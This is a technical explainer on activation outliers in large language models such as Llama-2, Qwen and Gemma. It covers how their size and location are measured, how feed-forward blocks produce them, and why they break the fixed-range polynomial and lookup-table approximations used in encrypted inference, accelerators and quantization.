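# Activation outliers in large language models and why fixed-range approximations fail on them

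## How a language model computes, and where fixed-range approximations replace its functions

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. To make each prediction, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. An activation outlier is an activation far larger than nearly all the others computed alongside it. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), Sun, Chen and colleagues studied Llama-2-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. In one of its hidden states (the vectors that pass from one layer to the next), they found that the median magnitude was 0.2 and about 99% of values were below 1.1. In *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (2026), Park, Park and colleagues found that inputs to the same model's normalization layers were as large as 2,244.

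Very large values do little harm in ordinary computing, since an exact square root works as well for 2,244 as for 2. But engineers who run a model on encrypted text, on cheap chips or in low-precision arithmetic often replace its functions with fixed-range approximations. These are polynomials, tables or short iterations that are accurate only for inputs in an interval chosen beforehand. An input outside that interval gives a wrong result, sometimes a wildly wrong one, and every later step of the model uses that result.

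### One token through one layer

Llama-2-7B turns each token into a vector of 4,096 numbers and passes it through 32 layers. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, because each layer adds its output to the vector and leaves the old contents in place. A layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward block works on each token alone. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the update for either block as

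$$h \leftarrow h + F(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)),$$

where $h$ is the token's vector and $F$ is the block. RMSNorm divides the vector by its root mean square:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)_i = \frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j h_j^2 + \epsilon}}.$$

Here $d$ is 4,096 and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The inverse square root is the hard part to approximate. Its input is the mean of the squares, and squaring widens the range. If one coordinate of a token is 2,244 and the rest are ordinary, the mean square is about 1,230; if all 4,096 coordinates have magnitude 0.5, it is 0.25. An approximation that works for both tokens has to cover inputs that differ by a factor of nearly 5,000.

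In the attention block, three learned matrices turn the normalized vector into a query, a key and a value. Llama-2-7B does this in 32 parallel heads, each with vectors of 128 numbers. The score $s_j$ of an earlier token $j$ is the dot product of the current token's query with the key of $j$, divided by $\sqrt{128}$. Softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(s)_j = \frac{e^{s_j - m}}{\sum_k e^{s_k - m}}, \qquad m = \max_k s_k.$$

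Subtracting the maximum $m$ does not change the result, but it keeps every exponent at or below zero, so the exponential cannot overflow. The head's output is the weighted sum of the value vectors. Another matrix combines the heads' outputs, and the block adds the result to the residual stream.

The feed-forward block starts with a second RMSNorm and then applies SwiGLU:

$$F(\tilde h) = W_{\mathrm{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}\tilde h)\odot(W_{\mathrm{up}}\tilde h)\big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}},$$

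where $\tilde h$ is the normalized vector and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gate and up matrices widen the vector to 11,008 numbers, and the down matrix brings it back to 4,096. SiLU is close to 0 for large negative inputs and close to $x$ for large positive ones, so all of its curvature sits in a band around zero. After the last layer, one final RMSNorm and a matrix produce a score for every token in the vocabulary.

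### Which functions read the raw residual stream

In this design only RMSNorm takes the residual stream directly as input. Softmax and SiLU receive numbers computed from normalized vectors, which limits how large those numbers can be. The output of RMSNorm always has length $\sqrt{4096} = 64$, so no coordinate can exceed 64. A SiLU input is the dot product of that vector with one row $w$ of the gate matrix, so its magnitude is at most $64\lVert w\rVert$. The attention scores are limited in the same way by the sizes of the query and key matrices.

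A bigger outlier in the stream barely changes the inputs of softmax and SiLU, because RMSNorm rescales the vector first. For example, the token with 2,244 in one coordinate has a root mean square of about 35, so RMSNorm maps the outlier to 64 and an ordinary 0.5 to roughly 0.014. An outlier of 200,000 would also come out as 64. The later functions receive only the direction of the vector, and the outlier already determines nearly all of that.

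The measurements fit this picture. In Llama-2-7B, RMSNorm receives inputs up to 2,244, while Park and colleagues recorded maxima of 39 for softmax and 23 for SiLU. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, found the largest activation in the residual stream in 22 of 24 newer models. Inputs to softmax and SiLU can still be large, though, because the learned matrices can have large rows. Yu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *NLI*, report SiLU inputs beyond ±100 in models such as Qwen3-8B.

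The ceiling also depends on RMSNorm being exact. If an approximate inverse square root returns a value ten times too large, every normalized number and every SiLU input computed from it will also be ten times too large. An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, so if the error affects both tokens, the score will be a hundred times too large. One out-of-range input to the normalization step can therefore push the inputs of the other two functions out of range as well.

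### Four terms for large values

An activation outlier is any activation far larger in magnitude than nearly all others in the same layer. For example, a SiLU input of 23 can be an outlier if its neighbours are near 0.3.

A massive activation is an outlier at one token and one coordinate that meets set numerical thresholds. Sun and colleagues, who coined the term in 2024, require a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median of the hidden state. Chen and colleagues apply the same thresholds but take the median over only that token's vector, so a borderline case can meet one definition and not the other. Massive activations are very rare. In Llama-2-7B, a short sentence gives a hidden state of about 40,000 numbers, and at most four of them qualify. These occur at the first token and at the first period or line break.

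An outlier dimension is a coordinate that is large for many tokens. Under the usual test, which Tim Dettmers and colleagues introduced in 2022, a coordinate qualifies if its magnitude exceeds 6 in more than a quarter of the layers and for more than 6% of the tokens, in at least about 90% of texts. The 2024 study found ten such coordinates in Llama-2-7B, none of which carried massive activations. A fix aimed only at the few special tokens with massive activations therefore leaves outlier dimensions untouched.

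An attention sink is a token that receives a great deal of attention whatever its meaning. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, give a common test, which counts a token as a sink if the total attention weight it receives from all tokens in the text exceeds $\tau$ times the average total per token. The weights each token assigns sum to 1, so that average is exactly 1. With $\tau = 1000$, a value they cite, only texts longer than 1,000 tokens can contain a sink, so the label depends on the threshold and the length of the text. A widely discussed explanation for sinks is that, because the weights must sum to 1, they collect on an uninformative token when no earlier token is relevant.

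Attention sinks and massive activations often fall on the same token, so the literature sometimes conflates them. A massive activation is a huge value in the residual stream, which makes RMSNorm hard to approximate over a fixed range. A sink is a share of attention between 0 and 1, and the only large number it involves is the score passed to softmax.

### Why engineers replace these functions

Encryption is the most pressing reason to replace a model's functions with fixed-range approximations. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a server compute on data that it cannot read. The client encrypts a prompt, the server runs the model on the ciphertexts, and only the client can decrypt the result. CKKS, the FHE scheme for approximate real numbers, packs thousands of values into one ciphertext and offers addition, multiplication and cyclic shifts of the packed values. Because addition and multiplication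 alone can only build polynomials, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation…* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which runs Llama-3-8B under CKKS, replaces the inverse square root, SiLU and the exponential with minimax polynomials. A minimax polynomial has the smallest worst-case error on the interval for a given degree.

Higher-degree polynomials require more computation in CKKS. A polynomial of degree $n$ needs about $\log_2(n+1)$ multiplications in sequence, and a ciphertext allows only a limited number before the server must refresh it with a slow step called bootstrapping. Bootstrapping also expects values in a fixed range, $[-1, 1]$, and loses precision quickly beyond it. For functions of limited smoothness, Fan and colleagues give a bound under which the sufficient degree grows in proportion to the length of the interval. Since one polynomial acts on all the packed values at once,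 a single outlier increases the computation for every ordinary value packed with it. The server can't directly check whether an input is in range, because CKKS has no comparison operation and a comparison would itself need an approximating polynomial.

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) instead splits each number into secret shares that individually reveal nothing, and several parties compute jointly on the shares. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 private-inference systems and found none that used conventional cryptography to protect a model larger than 13 billion parameters. They explain that multiplying by a weight matrix takes a single round of messages in MPC, whereas softmax and the other nonlinear functions need many. MPC can perform comparisons, but *TAMI-MPC* (2026) identifies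 them as the main bottleneck in three frameworks that it tests.

MPC systems therefore build their functions from additions and multiplications too, as far as they can. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) lists the standard recipes from CrypTen, an MPC library. For the exponential, the library computes $(1 + x/2^n)^{2^n}$ with $n = 8$, which takes eight squarings. For the inverse square root it uses Newton-Raphson iteration, repeated correction of a guess $y$:

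$$y \leftarrow \tfrac{1}{2}\,y\,(3 - x y^2).$$

Neither method works for every input. *SecMoE* (2026) describes how the BumbleBee system approximates the exponential in softmax. It returns 0 for inputs below −13 and uses six squarings between −13 and 0, with an average error within $2^{-10}$. Subtracting the maximum from the inputs gives the range a natural upper limit of 0, though finding the maximum requires comparisons. The mean square inside RMSNorm has no such natural upper limit.

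On unencrypted hardware, designers replace exact functions with lookup tables for speed. Exact softmax and SiLU take tens or even hundreds of clock cycles, according to *Mugi* (2026). Yu and colleagues report that Nvidia's H100 chip has 1,024 times as much capacity for linear arithmetic as for special functions. A model with attention heads of size 128 needs only 256 times as much, so the special functions become the bottleneck. A typical lookup table divides the input range into segments and stores a slope $k_i$ and an offset $b_i$ for each, and the chip returns $k_i x + b_i$. The accelerator in *Exploring Runtime-Configurable Piecewise Linear Function Interpolation for FPGA-Based LLM Hardware Acceleration* (2026) loads a new table whenever it switches functions, and reuses the same circuit for softmax.

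A comparison takes almost no computation on a chip, unlike in an encrypted program. *TriGen* (2026) uses comparisons to handle large SiLU inputs. When an input's magnitude is large, the processor stops using the table and returns 0 for negative inputs and $x$ for positive ones, which are the values SiLU approaches anyway. A table without such a rule is as vulnerable to out-of-range inputs as a polynomial. NN-LUT, an earlier table method, was designed for inputs from −5 to 5, which suited the small models of its time but is much narrower than the range of SiLU inputs in current models.

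### How calibration sets the interval

The usual way to choose the interval is calibration, which means running sample texts through the model, recording the inputs of each function, and fitting the approximation to their range. Fan and colleagues do this separately for every layer of Llama-3-8B, multiplying the observed extremes by 1.2 as a safety margin. If the largest SiLU input in some layer had magnitude 20, the interval would be $[-24, 24]$. They then search for the lowest polynomial degree that meets a chosen error limit on that interval. For softmax, finding the maximum score under encryption takes a lot of computation, so they instead subtract a fixed number estimated from the sample texts. If that number is too small, a score ends up above zero and leaves the interval of the exponential.

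Setting intervals layer by layer helps because input ranges differ widely between layers. In the model that *Cachemir* (2026) profiles, SiLU inputs run from −2.94 to 3.97 at layer 1 and from −31.63 to 24.50 at layer 31. Some systems instead fix their ranges once. *FESC* (2026), which runs a state-space model (an alternative to the transformer) under MPC, uses the same ranges for all tasks and text lengths, including $[-8, 0]$ for an exponential.

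The reliability of calibration depends on the sample. Fan and colleagues compared two text collections, WikiText-2 and C4, and found that the 99th-percentile magnitudes typically agreed, although some positions in the model deviated. This agreement is reassuring about ordinary values but much weaker evidence about outliers, which fall in the top 1% that the comparison leaves out. Fan and colleagues state that calibration cannot guarantee that every input stays in range. Park and colleagues use generous bounds for polynomials, where an out-of-range input produces an even larger output, and tighter bounds for bootstrapping, where a slight overshoot loses only some precision.

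Quantization, the storage of numbers in few bits, has the same problem in a simpler form. An 8-bit format has about 127 steps on each side of zero. Chen and colleagues note that engineers often set the step size so that the steps reach the largest value seen in calibration. If that value is 2,244, each step is almost 18 wide, and ordinary activations near 1 round to zero.

Most studies measure the damage from any of these substitutions with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so lower perplexity is better. Fan and colleagues, for instance, report an average loss of 2.539 for the exact Llama-3-8B, which gives a perplexity of 12.67. This means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 12 or 13 equally likely tokens. Perplexity also depends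 heavily on the test. Park and colleagues report 6.13 for the same model, so a perplexity is meaningful only when compared with the exact model's score on the same texts.

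## Surveys of released models: how large the outliers are and where they sit

Calibration works well only if the largest activations stay about the same size across texts. Surveys of released models test whether they do.

### Where the first studies found outliers

In 2024 Sun and colleagues ran 100 texts of 4,096 tokens each through open models from several families. Within each model, the massive activations appeared at only a few fixed coordinates of the hidden state. In Llama-2-7B these were coordinates 1415 and 2533, and in Llama-2-13B they were 2100 and 4743.

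The tokens that carried massive activations differed more between models. In Llama-2-13B, only the first token had them, whatever word it was. In Llama-2-7B, a text with no period or line break had only two massive activations instead of the usual four. In Mixtral-8x7B and Llama-2-70B, massive activations also appeared on commas and on words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" or "of". Llama-2-70B also had them on some digits, mostly in dates.

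The outliers' values barely depended on the text. Over the 100 texts, the largest activation in Llama-2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, about 5.5% of the mean. In Llama-2-13B, the average was −1,278 and the standard deviation 14.6. An activation near the median of Llama-2-7B averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, so the outliers varied far less relative to their means. Chat versions of the models mostly kept the same outlier positions and values.

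Part of this constancy follows from the design of the models. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token's vector depends only on that token. Many models place a fixed begin-of-text token before every input, so its activations are the same for every text. Sun and colleagues left this token out of their main experiments, so their first tokens did vary. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports similar constancy in Qwen3-4B, which has no begin-of-text token. The outlier token's vector kept nearly the same length and direction through the middle layers and across inputs from different tasks.

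Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) found exceptions in a wider comparison, *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, which tested 18 models with and without the begin-of-text token. Gemma-7B and two Gemma-2 models had massive activations only when the token was present, so calibrating them without it would give intervals far too narrow for normal use. In Falcon-7B and two Gemma-3 models, some massive activations fell on ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold". OLMo-2-7B had none.

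### Maxima in 27 newer checkpoints

Chen and colleagues surveyed 27 checkpoints from eight open model families in May 2026. The main comparison uses 24 of them, and the other three are instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5. Every model processed the same 5,000 texts, about 19.5 million tokens. The texts are a mix of English web pages, code, mathematics, reference works, Chinese and some less common languages. Chen and colleagues truncated texts at 4,096 tokens, which shortened 93% of them.

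They recorded activations at six places in each model:

- the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer)
- the hidden state after each layer
- the output of each attention block
- the output of each feed-forward block
- the inputs to the gate function, which is SiLU in most of these models
- the output of the final normalization

The survey's list does not include softmax scores or the mean squares inside RMSNorm, so engineers cannot take an interval for either directly from it, although a large hidden-state value does imply a large mean square.

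A single unusual text can determine the maximum, so Chen and colleagues repeated the measurement for four models on five random subsets of 1,000 texts and five of 2,000. The maxima had the same order of magnitude as in the full run. The standard deviation across subsets was at most 10.1% of the mean for the 1,000-text subsets and 8.2% for the 2,000-text subsets.

Those figures are reliable enough for the order of magnitude, but less so for setting an approximation interval. RMSNorm squares its inputs, so an outlier 10% above the calibrated maximum raises the mean square by up to 21%, slightly more than Fan and colleagues' safety factor of 1.2 allows.

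The table lists seven of the checkpoints. Chen and colleagues report a peak for one representative layer of each model, and the maximum over the whole model can be much higher.

| Model | Feed-forward design | Peak in the representative layer | Maximum over the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | mixture of experts | 132 | 132 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | dense | 167 | about 1,850 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | mixture of experts | 1,512 | 1,512 |
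| Qwen2.5-32B | dense | 22,144 | 30,848 |
| Qwen3-32B | dense | 35,328 | 35,328 |
| gpt-oss-20b | mixture of experts | 43,008 | at least 43,008 |
| gemma-3-27b-it | dense | 696,320 | 696,320 |

The figure of about 1,850 for Qwen3.5-27B is the maximum of 132 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B multiplied by 14.0, the reported ratio between the two models' maxima. The whole-model figure for gpt-oss-20b is a lower bound because the model's maximum is in a feed-forward output, for which Chen and colleagues give no value.

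The highest maximum activation among the surveyed models is about 5,300 times the lowest. If one outlier dominates the vector in both of those models and the vectors are equally wide, the inputs to the inverse square root differ by a factor of about 28 million. No single polynomial of practical degree covers that range, so an interval that suits one model can't be assumed to suit another. The largest value also exceeds the range of the common 16-bit floating-point format.

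### What the maximum depends on

Parameter count is a poor predictor of a model's largest activation. Within a family, the maximum usually grows with size. In Qwen2.5, it was 7,968 at 1.5 billion parameters, 13,248 at 7 billion and 30,848 at 32 billion. Gemma-2 is an exception, with a lower maximum in the 9-billion model than in the 2-billion one. Size explains almost none of the difference between families. Gemma-3-27b-it reached a value nearly 380 times that of Qwen3.5-27B, which has about the same number of parameters. The maximum also shows no steady trend over time. At around 30 billion parameters, it rose slightly from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 and then fell by a factor of about 19 in Qwen3.5, whereas it rose sharply from Gemma-2 to Gemma-3.

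Mixture-of-experts models had much lower activation peaks than dense models in the two matched comparisons. Each layer of a dense model has one feed-forward network and uses all of it for every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B peaked 23.4 times lower than the dense Qwen3-32B, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B peaked 14.0 times lower than the dense Qwen3.5-27B.

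Two pairs from one developer are weak evidence for a general rule, and Chen and colleagues caution that the paired models may also differ in training. Other mixture-of-experts models have high peaks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reached at least 43,008, and Sun and colleagues found 7,100 in Mixtral-8x7B, against 2,622 in the dense Llama-2-7B. The largest output from a single expert also varies widely between models. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, measured 616 in DeepSeek-R1, 744 in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 5,600 in Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct.

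The other matched comparisons gave smaller differences. The maximum in text-only Qwen2.5 models was 1.4 to 1.6 times as high as in the versions that also process images. Instruction tuning left the maximum of Qwen2.5 almost unchanged at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and lowered it from 30,848 to 22,144 at 32 billion. This drop came in the late layers, while the high values in the middle layers remained. Across the released training checkpoints of Ling-mini, the maximum grew from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion. An interval calibrated on one version of a model can therefore be too narrow for a later one.

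### The massive-activation test and the size of the risk

Of the 24 main checkpoints, 20 passed the test for massive activations. That count is slightly doubtful because the printed peaks for two of the 20, gemma-2-2b and Qwen3.5-27B, are only about 59 and 742 times the printed medians, short of the required 1,000.

Whether a model passes is also a poor guide to how hard it is to approximate. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 7,968 but failed because the median in that token's vector was 13.9, giving a ratio of only about 570. The other three failures were Qwen3.5 models with small peaks throughout. An approximate inverse square root has to handle the 7,968 whatever the median is, so Chen and colleagues treat the plain maximum as the main measure. In a small side test, larger maxima also coincided with larger rounding errors in 8-bit formats.

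Only two models had their maximum outside the residual stream: gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-0.8B, whose modest peak of 122 appeared after the final normalization.

The survey also lists the hundred largest values in each representative layer, which gives some evidence of whether outliers stay constant across texts. In Qwen3-32B the largest was 35,328 and the hundredth 34,304, a gap of 3%. This clustering would be expected if nearly the same value recurs from text to text, as Sun and colleagues had found in older models. In gemma-2-9b the largest was 1,656, the tenth 808 and the hundredth 294. Because so few activations come close to that maximum, it could change considerably with another sample.

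### How the peaks vary with depth

Chen and colleagues sort the models into two patterns by eye. In Qwen2.5 and gpt-oss, the largest activation rises sharply in an early or middle layer and then stays high over many layers. In Qwen3.5 and Gemma, it rises gradually and often peaks in a late layer.

Llama-2-7B shows the jump clearly in the 2024 study. Its massive activations appeared in the output of layer 2, stayed nearly constant until layer 30 and then shrank. Owen and colleagues saw the steady rise in Gemma-2-2B and several Gemma-3 models, and suspect it happens because these models normalize both before and after each block. A jump allows narrow intervals only in the first few layers and perhaps the last, while a steady rise lets engineers save computation in more layers by giving each layer its own interval.

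Hybrid models show a third arrangement. These models, such as Qwen3.5, mix layers of ordinary (full) attention with layers of linear attention. Full attention compares every token with all earlier ones, which becomes slow for long texts. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size. In August 2026, Su, Sun and colleagues studied hybrids in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*. For each text, they picked the token that received the most attention and followed its largest activation from layer to layer.

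The main test ran 24-layer models on 500 texts. The models came in two sizes (340 million and 1.3 billion parameters) and used five types of linear attention. When one layer in 12 used full attention, the activation peaked in the layer just before full attention in more than 99% of cases, compared with about 9% expected for a layer picked at random. Activations on ordinary tokens often peaked there too, but they rose much less.

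Su and colleagues trained small models with a single full-attention layer at position 4, 12 or 20, and the spike moved with that layer. They also traced one coordinate through a larger model, where layer 11 wrote the outlier into the residual stream and layer 12, which used full attention, added an update of opposite sign that cancelled most of it.

The spikes merged as the share of full-attention layers increased. In the 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid built on Gated DeltaNet, the type of linear attention that Qwen3.5 uses, the average height between spikes rose from 33 with full attention in one of every 12 layers to 304 with it in one of every three. With full attention in every layer, the spikes form the long plateau of an ordinary model.

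Spikes before full attention also appeared in 12 public hybrids with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters, though their size varied widely. The average height between spikes was 14 to 24 in Qwen3.5, 38 to 51 in Kimi Linear and 245 to 413 in Nemotron-H. These are averages at one token, so they are lower than the maxima in Chen and colleagues' survey, which found 132 in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, where the average between spikes is about 20. Qwen3.5's full-attention layers also have a gate on their output, which may help explain the family's low maxima, since adding such a gate to small hybrids lowered the peaks in Su and colleagues' experiments. Because the spikes occur before full attention, the normalization just before each full-attention layer needs the widest approximation interval.

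### Why a sample maximum is not a bound

All these numbers are the largest values seen in particular texts, and a new text can exceed them. If a new text comes from the same mix as the 5,000 in the sample, each of the 5,001 texts is equally likely to hold the largest value, so the chance that the new text exceeds the sample maximum is at most 1 in 5,001, or 0.02%. A service that processed a million such texts a day could expect up to about 200 of them to exceed it. Llama-2-7B has 65 normalization steps, so if the interval for each step ended exactly at its sample maximum, up to about 1.3% of texts could go out of range at one or more steps. A safety margin lowers these rates by an amount that depends on how far the new maxima overshoot, which the surveys did not measure.

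The calculation fails for texts unlike the sample. Chen and colleagues used at most 4,096 tokens per text, although several models they tested accept 32,000 to 128,000. They also note that long chains of mathematical reasoning and records of tool use might produce different activations.

Separate measurements of Llama-2-7B disagree. Park and colleagues report a maximum of 2,244, while the peaks in Sun and colleagues' 100 texts average 2,557. The two groups used different texts and set-ups. When one outlier dominates the vector, the higher value gives a mean square about 30% larger, so an interval that ended 20% above the mean square for 2,244 would be too short for the average text in Sun and colleagues' sample.

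## Analysis of trained weights: how a few layers produce extreme values

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues (not the team behind the 2024 study of massive activations) traced activation outliers block by block through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add huge values to a few coordinates of a token's vector. The residual stream carries these values through the middle of the model, and a few late blocks cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign.

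### Where the values enter and leave

Sun and colleagues call the blocks where massive activations enter step-up blocks, and the blocks where they leave step-down blocks. They number the blocks in order, so odd blocks are attention and even blocks are feed-forward. In Llama-2-7B, the massive activations enter at block 4, the feed-forward block of layer 2, and leave at block 62, the feed-forward block of layer 31. In Qwen3-8B, they enter at block 14, in layer 7, and leave at blocks 70 and 72, in the last two layers.

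| Model | Blocks | Step-up | Step-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

All the step-up blocks in the table are feed-forward blocks, but blocks 55, 79 and 95, which help cancel the massive activation, are attention blocks. The blocks in between also add to the affected coordinates, but the amounts are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activation, so the total hardly changes. *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) describes the same rise, plateau and cancellation.

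In Llama-2-7B, the extreme value from block 4 is present in the inputs of blocks 5 to 62, so 58 of the model's 65 normalization steps receive it and need a wide interval. The first four and the last three do not.

### How a feed-forward block squares its input

A SwiGLU block multiplies together two vectors computed from the same input. It applies SiLU to one of them (the gate vector) first, but for tokens with massive activations this makes almost no difference. On 1,024 sentences, Sun and colleagues compared the gate vector before and after SiLU at the step-up and step-down blocks of Llama-2-7B. For these tokens, neither its direction nor its length changed much. If SiLU simply returns its input, output coordinate $k$ of the block is

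$$F_k \approx \sum_i D_{ki}\,(g_i\cdot\tilde h)(u_i\cdot\tilde h) = \tilde h^\top S_k \tilde h, \qquad S_k = \tfrac12\sum_i D_{ki}\,(g_i u_i^\top + u_i g_i^\top).$$

Here $\tilde h$ is the normalized input, $g_i$ and $u_i$ are the $i$-th rows of the gate and up matrices, and $D_{ki}$ is an entry of the down matrix. Every term contains $\tilde h$ twice, so the output is a quadratic form in $\tilde h$, and doubling $\tilde h$ would make the output four times as large.

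A symmetric matrix such as $S_k$ has perpendicular unit eigenvectors $s_m$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_m$, and the quadratic form equals $\sum_m \lambda_m (s_m\cdot\tilde h)^2$. For most coordinates no eigenvalue stands out. For the coordinates that carry massive activations, Sun and colleagues found one eigenvalue, $\lambda_\star$, that was orders of magnitude larger than the rest, so its term alone gives nearly the whole output. RMSNorm sets the length of $\tilde h$ to $\sqrt d$, so the dot product with the matching eigenvector $s_\star$ is $\sqrt d\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. Squaring it gives

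$$F_k \approx \lambda_\star (s_\star\cdot\tilde h)^2 = \lambda_\star\, d\cos^2\theta.$$

In Llama-2-7B, where $d = 4096$, a token with a cosine of 0.5 gets a value of $1{,}024\,\lambda_\star$, and a token with a cosine of 0.05 gets $10.24\,\lambda_\star$. A vector in a random direction has a squared cosine of 1/4,096 on average, so it gets about $\lambda_\star$. With an eigenvalue of only 2.5, the token with a cosine of 0.5 would get 2,560, about the size of the largest massive activations in this model, while a random vector would get about 2.5.

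The eigenvalue is large because, for the affected coordinates, the down matrix has a few unusually large entries $D_{ki}$ and the matching rows $g_i$ and $u_i$ point in nearly the same direction. The input's dot products with these two rows therefore grow together, and the large entry multiplies their product. Quadratic forms with such high gain occur only in step-up and step-down blocks.

All the affected coordinates also share nearly the same trigger direction $s_\star$, so a token that lines up with it gets massive activations in all of them at once. The ratios between these activations stay almost the same from text to text because they are ratios of eigenvalues, which do not change after training.

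Unlike a sample maximum, the formula also gives an upper bound that holds for any input text. Because a cosine cannot exceed 1, the block can add at most about $\lambda_\star d$, or 10,240 for an eigenvalue of 2.5. This bound is loose because it is four times the value at a cosine of 0.5, which allows a mean square 16 times as large. It also assumes exact normalization, and if $\tilde h$ is 10% too long, the block's output is 21% too large.

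Because the quadratic form omits SiLU, it gives the same output for $\tilde h$ and $-\tilde h$, but the real block does not. If the gate and up values are both 5, SiLU returns 4.97 and the product is about 25. If both are −5, SiLU returns −0.03 and the product is only 0.17. *Mind the Spike* (Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) therefore kept SiLU in the calculation and searched numerically for the input direction that produces the largest output. In every model checked, that direction matched the eigenvector with a cosine of at least 0.999, so the quadratic form identifies the correct axis, and SiLU determines which of the two opposite directions along it produces the large output.

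Blocks without a gate provide some indirect evidence for the role of squaring. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) compared activation functions in such blocks. Squaring the output of ReLU, which returns positive inputs unchanged and 0 for the rest, made the outliers at layer 2 between 4 and 25 times larger.

### Which tokens line up with the trigger direction

Almost any token aligns with the trigger direction when it comes first in the sequence. Sun and colleagues put each of the 32,000 vocabulary items of Llama-2-7B in first position, and 31,887 of them (99.65%) developed massive activations. The share was at least 98% in the six other models they tested. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings were still close to their initial values, probably because they seldom appeared in training.

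This happens because the first token can attend only to itself. Its attention weight is always 1, so the attention block multiplies the normalized vector by a matrix that is the same for every text. In these models, that matrix turns the vector toward $s_\star$. Later tokens receive a mixture of other tokens' values, which usually points elsewhere.

Periods and line breaks reach the same direction in a similar way. RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale factor after the division. The embeddings of these tokens are nearly parallel to the vector of scale factors, so they are unusually long after normalization. In many early attention heads, a period then attends mostly to itself, much as if it were the first token.

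Three experiments support this explanation. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) imitated the first token's situation in Llama-2 by blocking a later token from attending to anything before it. It also directly raised the variance of a later token's attention output, and with enough amplification the token consistently became a dominant attention sink. Ngnawé and colleagues fed artificial vectors into the first position and found that vectors in every direction they tried triggered massive activations if they were short enough. This is probably because normalization makes the attention block's output independent of the input's length, so the output outweighs a short input and sets the direction of their sum.

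A model can also contain amplifiers that its usual inputs never trigger. Ngnawé and colleagues studied 25 vision-language models, each built by connecting an image encoder to a text-only language model. Image tokens developed massive activations in only ten of them. Those ten were built on six text-only models, and in three of the six, image tokens passed through one to 15 blocks capable of producing massive activations before reaching the block that produced them. At that block, the tokens that spiked had median cosines with the trigger direction between 0.08 and 0.62, depending on the model, while 99% of the other tokens had cosines below 0.05. Calibration on ordinary text would probably miss such an amplifier.

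### One layer's normalization and feed-forward weights

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* traces massive activations to one layer in each model, called the Massive Emergence Layer. Its findings mostly agree with those of Sun and colleagues where the two studies overlap. For Qwen3-8B the layer is 7, which contains block 14, and for Qwen2.5-7B it is 4, which contains block 8. Sun and colleagues also found a second step-up block in Qwen2.5-7B, in layer 5, so the "single layer" is an approximation.

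The two accounts differ mainly in the weight they give to normalization. In Qwen3-4B, the first token's vector was much longer than those of the other tokens after the RMSNorm before layer 7's feed-forward block, and its values were concentrated on the coordinates with the largest scale factors. Sun and colleagues include these factors in the gate and up matrices, so their $S_k$ already contains the effect. The two accounts therefore describe much the same mechanism but divide it up differently.

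The single-layer account also includes tests that remove each component in turn. Without the RMSNorm, the massive activation was still there but much smaller. Without the feed-forward block, large values still appeared in the middle layers and then faded with depth. The feed-forward block is needed to sustain the outlier in Qwen3-4B, but other parts of the model can produce a weaker one.

The location is less settled for Llama 3. The single-layer study gives layer 6 for Llama-3.1-8B and layer 7 for its instruction-tuned version. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prevented the outlier in the closely related Llama-3-8B by removing what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token. The findings may differ because the models do, or because the layer with the sharpest rise need not be the one where the growth starts.

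### From a massive activation to an attention sink

Every block after the step-up block receives the token through RMSNorm, which leaves little except the massive activations. Suppose a vector of 4,096 numbers has 2,000 in one coordinate, 1,000 in another and 0.5 in all the rest. RMSNorm turns these into about 57.2, 28.6 and 0.014. If the two large values were 20% higher, it would turn them into 57.2, 28.6 and 0.012. Tokens whose massive activations have the same ratio therefore end up with nearly the same vector. Sun and colleagues confirmed this in Llama-2-7B, where the vectors of such tokens pointed in various directions before the step-up block and in almost the same direction after it.

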